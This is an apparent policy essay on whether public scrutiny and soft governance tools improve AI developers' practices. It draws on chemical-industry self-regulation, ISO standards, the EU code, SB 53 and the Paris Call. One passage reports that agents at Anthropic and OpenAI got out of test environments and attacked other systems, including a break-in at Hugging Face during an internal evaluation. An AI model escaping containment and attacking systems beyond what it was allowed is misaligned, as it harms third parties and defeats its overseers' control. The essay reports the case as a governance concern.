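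The new disclosures are good evidence that public scrutiny changed what companies did. For example, AI21 Labs and Writer first published the carbon emissions from building their models in response to the index, and it is hard to see why else they would have done so just then. The evidence that these changes last is weaker, since AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing its emissions by 2025.

Stelling and colleagues make a more general claim, that research suggests AI companies "often respond to public evaluation", particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The four works they cite are thin support for it:

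- Two, from 1997 and 2008, are about how a company's social record helps it attract employees.
- One is a reference entry on naming and shaming corporate offenders.
- One is a 1997 study of contraceptive use among adolescents in Nigerian schools, which is presumably a citation error.

None of the titles mentions AI. The work on hiring is still relevant because AI developers compete hard for researchers, but it supports only the first step of the argument. A company that wants a better reputation among applicants could improve its conduct, or it could spend money on publicity or higher salaries instead.

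xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened parts of their safety frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. This shows that scrutiny is not always enough to stop companies from weakening their frameworks, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the two companies might have weakened theirs further if nobody had been watching.

### How scrutiny can backfire

Companies can respond to a bad score by trying to avoid being scored again. *On the Difficulties of Incentivizing Online Privacy through Transparency* (2018) describes how researchers scanned German health insurers' websites, ranked them and sent the insurers the results. Almost all of the insurers that replied passed the report to their IT departments. But nine complained, most of them with poor ranks, and eight of the nine asked the researchers to exclude them from future scans. Three insurers said they were looking into whether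 the scan had been an illegal attack.

The ranking itself seems to have caused much of the anger. In one of the two groups the researchers contacted, five of the six complaints mentioned it. A private report on the same faults might have led to as many repairs with fewer threats.

AI developers can avoid scrutiny more easily, for example by declining to send the transparency index a report. Only half as many sent one in 2025 as in 2024. Raters who rely on companies' cooperation may lose evidence if they grade harshly, but they would miss a great deal if they used only public information.

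A company can also improve its reported results by changing the test instead of fixing the problem. After the face-analysis audit, IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the results to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence. That may be a reasonable way to use the software, but the original audit didn't apply that threshold.

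Even a sincere attempt to fix a problem can cause harm that nobody is measuring. IBM, for example, collected photographs from Flickr to make its training data more diverse, without giving the people who had uploaded them a chance to consent.

#### Avoiding last place

Rankings might also encourage companies to settle for middling scores. Wan and colleagues suggest this is why the five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 transparency index all scored between 31 and 46. They think major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If they are right, a ranking may lead the worst companies to improve but have little effect on the others.

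The members' other results don't fit this explanation well. Forum members took the top six places in the study of the White House pledges, so they don't always aim for the middle. They haven't always ranked in the middle of the transparency index either. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Anthropic didn't submit a report in 2025, which a company trying to manage its rank would be unlikely to do.

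A simpler explanation is that these companies disclose whatever is unlikely to hurt them. Anthropic and OpenAI each passed at most three of the 34 items on data, computing power and other inputs, where openness could help competitors or people suing over copyright. Anthropic must therefore have passed at least 43 of the other 66 items (65%) to reach its total of 46, and OpenAI at least 32 (48%) to reach 35. A very low score on inputs and a fair score on the rest produce a middling total, even if neither company was aiming for one.

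Microsoft's behavior fits Wan and colleagues' explanation better. It belongs to the Forum but declined to take part in 2025, and the researchers left it out, so it could not come last. The next edition could test this further. If members mainly want to avoid the bottom of the ranking, Meta has the most reason to improve, since it scored lowest among them, with 31 points.

### A study that could settle the question

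The obvious experiment is to criticize some AI developers at random and leave the others alone. But there are too few leading developers for that, and they all read the criticism of their rivals. It would work better to randomize the faults that critics publicize:

1. Testers find 40 specific, fixable faults at each of nine developers, such as a missing whistleblowing policy or a system card that doesn't name the outside testers.
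2. They privately tell each developer about all 40 faults on the same day.
3. They draw lots, publish half of each developer's faults immediately and hold back the rest for six months.
4. At the end of the six months, people who don't know which faults were public check which ones the developer has fixed.
5. They check again after two years to see which repairs have lasted.

Suppose 180 faults are made public and 180 are kept private, and the developers fix 63 of the public faults (35%) and 36 of the private ones (20%). Publicity then raised the repair rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24. The interval would be wider if it accounted for the fact that each developer's decisions about its faults are related. A new law, a lawsuit or a change of chief executive would affect both groups alike, so none of these could easily explain the difference.

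The study would probably underestimate the effect of publicity, because a developer might also fix the faults that were kept private if it expected them to come out later. It would also have to leave out serious dangers, because nobody should keep those quiet for six months for an experiment. So it could show whether publicity leads a developer to publish a whistleblowing policy, but not whether it would lead one to hold back a valuable model.

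For decisions of that size, the best evidence would be internal company records showing what leaders were worried about when they decided. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make some of these records public. Emails from July and August 2026 might show whether OpenAI wrote its new monitoring rules because of the break-in itself, the news coverage or the state's investigation.

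## Choosing soft governance tools that improve practice

Bad publicity fades, so people who want companies to stay careful also rely on steadier tools, such as standards, codes and regular reports. Most of these tools are only a few years old in AI, and few studies have compared companies that use them with similar companies that don't. Older industries have used them for decades, and researchers have measured what happened to pollution and accidents there.

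### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main trade association began requiring its members to join a program called Responsible Care. Companies adopted more than 100 management practices, set their own targets and graded their own progress every year. The targets could be loose. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, one code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company might have complied by using less office paper.

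King and Lenox studied federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of business, and compared the prediction with its actual emissions. Members were dirtier than similar companies before the program started. Afterward, they improved no faster than non-members, and some analyses suggest they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone looking only at members could easily have mistaken the program for a success.

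Companies may have joined because their pollution was unusually hard to cut, which would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, whatever its own record. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership didn't reduce pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to that of similar plants, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

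The program seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. Another method gave an estimate of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. One likely reason for the better result is that an explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while other people bear most of the harm from pollution. Companies will readily borrow safety methods from each other to save money, but they need more of a push when the benefits go to someone else.

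### What audits and penalties add

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a somewhat better record. A factory that adopts it reviews its effects on the environment, writes a plan, makes someone responsible for the plan and corrects problems. The factory may simply declare that it complies, but the standard's publisher encourages it to get a certificate from an outside auditor.

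In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for their earlier records. Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* also found that certified facilities complied better with government regulations.

Results from other studies vary. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that measured environmental effects directly. Eight found gains, though one of those had no uncertified factories for comparison. Six found no significant effect, one had mixed results, and one found that certification made energy efficiency worse. The 2025 study covers 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022 and links wider certification within a company to lower energy use per unit of output and lower greenhouse gas emissions.

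Outside audits alone may not explain ISO 14001's better record, even though Responsible Care didn't require them in its early years. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that it had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but audits alone evidently don't greatly improve an industry's performance.

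The consequences of a bad audit may matter more. ISO 14001's own penalties are weak, but some customers, such as Ford, have required suppliers to hold a certificate, so a supplier that fails its audit could lose business. By contrast, a board member of the chemical association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the Responsible Care rules.

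American nuclear operators have an industry body backed by a regulator. The body has twice passed its assessment of an operator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite research that credits the body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because there were few nuclear operators and regulation limited competition between them. There are also few leading AI developers, but they compete fiercely, so they probably need outside penalties at least as much as the chemical companies did. The companies that signed September's White House accord have promised to hire auditors, but the accord doesn't penalize a company that ignores the auditors' findings.

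### Management standards for AI

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four functions. A company assigns responsibility for AI risk (govern), works out where a system could do harm (map), tests for that harm (measure), and decides what to fix first (manage). Any organization can use the framework for free. Nobody certifies the result, so a company can say it follows the framework whether it has reorganized its testing or only read the document.

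Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023. To qualify, a company writes an AI policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls and audits itself. An outside body then checks the documents and the practice, and returns for regular follow-up audits. The standard uses the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting as ISO 14001, so the mixed results for ISO 14001 are probably the best available guide to what ISO/IEC 42001 can achieve.

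Both standards are most useful to a company that wants to manage AI well but doesn't know how, such as a hospital buying its first diagnostic tool. They do less to restrain a frontier developer, because the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. A certified company's models may also still be dangerous, because the certificate covers only how the company manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no independent audit of Anthropic's safety testing.

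Laws can give companies a legal reason to use these standards while keeping them voluntary. Texas's 2025 AI law, for instance, gives a company a possible defense if it finds a violation through its own review and otherwise follows the NIST framework's guidance on generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use recognized standards in their safety frameworks.

### The Hiroshima reports

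The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting scheme to go with it. Companies answer standard questions on topics such as how they find risks, secure their models and label AI-made content. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages companies to update them every year. It also lists participants online, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is not an endorsement or certification.

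For *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), the OECD analyzed submissions from 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, advisers and educational institutions. It found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as deliberately attacking their own models and using AI tools to study how models behave. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), larger developers had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in client contracts.

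These findings describe what companies say they do. The analysis has no comparison group, so it can't establish whether reporting improved anything, and careful companies may have been more willing to take part. Still, participants reported internal benefits. *Reporting Framework*, a page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes better internal coordination as one of them. This is plausible, since a company can't explain who handles an incident until its staff agree.

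The reports are hard to compare, though. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, writes that they vary widely, partly because the form allows unstructured answers. Many companies also said EU legislation influenced how they govern AI, which makes it even harder to credit the scheme for any improvement.

The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the OECD has designed a second version to attract a wider range of organizations. More participants would help smaller companies learn from each other, but the OECD could learn more about the leading developers by asking them narrower questions. For example, it could ask how many outside testers examined a company's latest model before employees began using it widely. That is much harder to answer with a statement of good intentions than a general question about how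 the company evaluates risks.

Companies may also prefer this scheme because it doesn't grade them. Anthropic and Microsoft both reported to the OECD in 2025, but neither sent a report to that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which would have scored it. An ungraded report is better than nothing, and outsiders can score it themselves. But a scheme that companies find comfortable may leave out the information that matters most.

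### How voluntary rules gain legal force

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The code fills in the details. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to:

1. Write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, the regulator for these models.
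2. Assess each model before release, usually with help from independent evaluators.
3. Send the office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable.
4. Report serious incidents quickly, for example within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach.

Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the law. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

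Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Comparing companies that signed with those that didn't is a rough way to separate the effect of signing from the effect of the law. Meta published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached, even though it hadn't signed. Mistral signed but came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but the legal duties may well have mattered more than the signatures.

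The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in revenue is €600 million.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and attacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the law has a serious gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation.

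#### California's version

SB 53 gives legal force to the safety framework a company writes for itself. It also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, so repeated breaches could cost more, though still far less than the largest EU fines.

In February 2026 Fortune reported an early allegation that a developer had broken SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. SB 53 makes this a dispute about whether OpenAI broke the law as well as whether it kept its word, which gives people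 a stronger reason to settle what the framework's wording means.

The same pressure could make frameworks worse. A company risks a fine if it promises to stop at a precise threshold and then passes it, but risks very little if it promises to "consider appropriate measures". A law that punishes broken promises therefore needs to set some minimum content for them, or lawyers may remove the details that make a framework useful. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but leaves the thresholds to the company. The EU arrangement is stronger here because a regulator can ask whether the company's measures are good enough, as well as whether it followed them.

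### Industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* describes its work as identifying good practices, supporting research and helping companies and others share information. This can save members a lot of duplicated work. If one company discovers a new way for attackers to get past its safeguards, it can warn the others before the attackers try it on them.

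The Forum is much less able to make a reluctant member spend money or delay a product, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a shared agreement. Members also benefit from the group's reputation whether or not they do the work. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because a shared standard can make careful and careless companies look alike.

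Chemical companies share a reputation, so one company's accident can harm the others. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this harm fell after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members may have earned part of this protection by having fewer accidents. But companies can gain it even if they keep polluting, so a better reputation is poor evidence of better conduct.

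#### The proposed standards body

In September 2026 CNN reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and a federal agency oversees. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, so it has much more power than a trade association.

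According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis wants the AI version to start more gently, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency that can block releases from the start. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and could restrict their access to models and markets.

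Hassabis's plan has the advantage that companies could start before Congress acts. They could work out which tests are informative, and lawmakers could later require those tests. The danger is that the voluntary stage might never end. While it lasts, a company that expects to fail can decline to take part, and one that fails can release its model anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks outside the company, and a duty to fix the problems.

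The largest companies might also write rules that suit themselves. They already have the lawyers and security teams to comply, and a smaller rival may not. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want a similar arrangement in Europe, with evolving industry practices alongside government oversight. Developers' expertise is a good reason to involve them, but it doesn't justify letting them decide who meets the rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* sensibly recommends that governments use the companies' offer and add the enforcement themselves.

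The body's founders could show they are serious by setting a date when the reviews become mandatory and giving most seats on its board to people who don't work for developers. They should also agree in advance to publish the name of any company that releases a model after failing a review. Antitrust law might complicate a collective boycott, but publishing test results should be easier to defend.

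### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. Sources differ on who signed. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

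The most useful promise is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. An outsider with access could test this by asking a company to stop a harmless evaluation and timing how long it takes. OpenAI would be a good place to start, because its tool for halting evaluations across the company was still in development in August.

The declaration also calls for publishing evaluation results in a standard format and in a shared public collection. That could fix one of the main weaknesses of the Hiroshima reports if the format requires companies to include bad results. Signers may withhold sensitive findings, which is reasonable for a weapons test but could be abused.

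Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. The signers also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but gave few details. They recognized the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits.

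The declaration could still matter if governments build on it. The signers promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. This commits them to little where no such standards exist, but a signer would find it embarrassing to fight a standard that its government later adopts. The missing signatures limit how much the declaration can do about the race between developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with Google and Meta.

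### Conditions from buyers and insurers

A large customer can sometimes enforce a standard faster than a regulator. The customer can write a requirement into the contract, such as ISO/IEC 42001 certification or prompt notice of incidents, and stop paying if the supplier doesn't meet it. Ford's demand for ISO 14001 certificates worked this way. A customer can also see evidence that the supplier won't publish.

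Pressure from buyers works best when they have other suppliers to choose from. A small business can't dictate terms to OpenAI, though a government or a major cloud company might. Buyers care mostly about harm to themselves. A bank will ask whether a model leaks customer data, but it has less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

Insurers can reward careful companies with lower premiums. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million claim, and better monitoring would reduce it to 1%. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $100,000, so an insurer could cut the yearly premium by up to $100,000. The full cut would more than cover monitoring that costs $60,000. The insurer could also require the monitoring as a condition of cover and refuse a claim if the company had switched it off.

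Insurance is less suited to catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and severe AI accidents have been rare. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Exclusions make it clear to companies that they will have to pay for their own AI mistakes, but they give insurers no reason to check how companies use AI.

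### Matching the tool to the problem

Choosing a tool should start with why a company isn't being careful. A company that doesn't know how to test its AI may need only a good standard and some advice. One that knows about a danger but doesn't disclose it needs a duty to report, with someone checking what it leaves out. Guidance and transparency won't help much if a company is afraid of losing to rivals, because it would still lose customers by being careful. That company needs a rule that applies to its rivals too.

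The table gives the problem that each tool is best suited to, though several can help with more than one.

| Tool | Problem it can help fix | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Missing know-how | Staff with the time and authority to use it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Missing know-how | Outside audits, and customers who care about the certificate |
| Hiroshima reports | Hidden practice | Specific questions and checks on the answers |
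| EU code of practice | Vague promises | A regulator that judges whether safeguards are adequate and uses its fines |
| Published frameworks under SB 53 | Vague promises | Minimum content, so that companies can't escape the law by promising less |
| Frontier Model Forum | Missing know-how | Members willing to share their failures as well as their methods |
| Proposed standards body | Fear of losing to rivals | Mandatory membership and the power to keep a failed model off the market |
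| Paris Call | Hidden practice | A common format for test results, deadlines and the missing developers |
| Buyers' conditions | Hidden practice | Buyers with other suppliers to choose from and the right to see evidence |
| Insurers' conditions | Vague promises | Measurable safeguards and losses that the policy covers |
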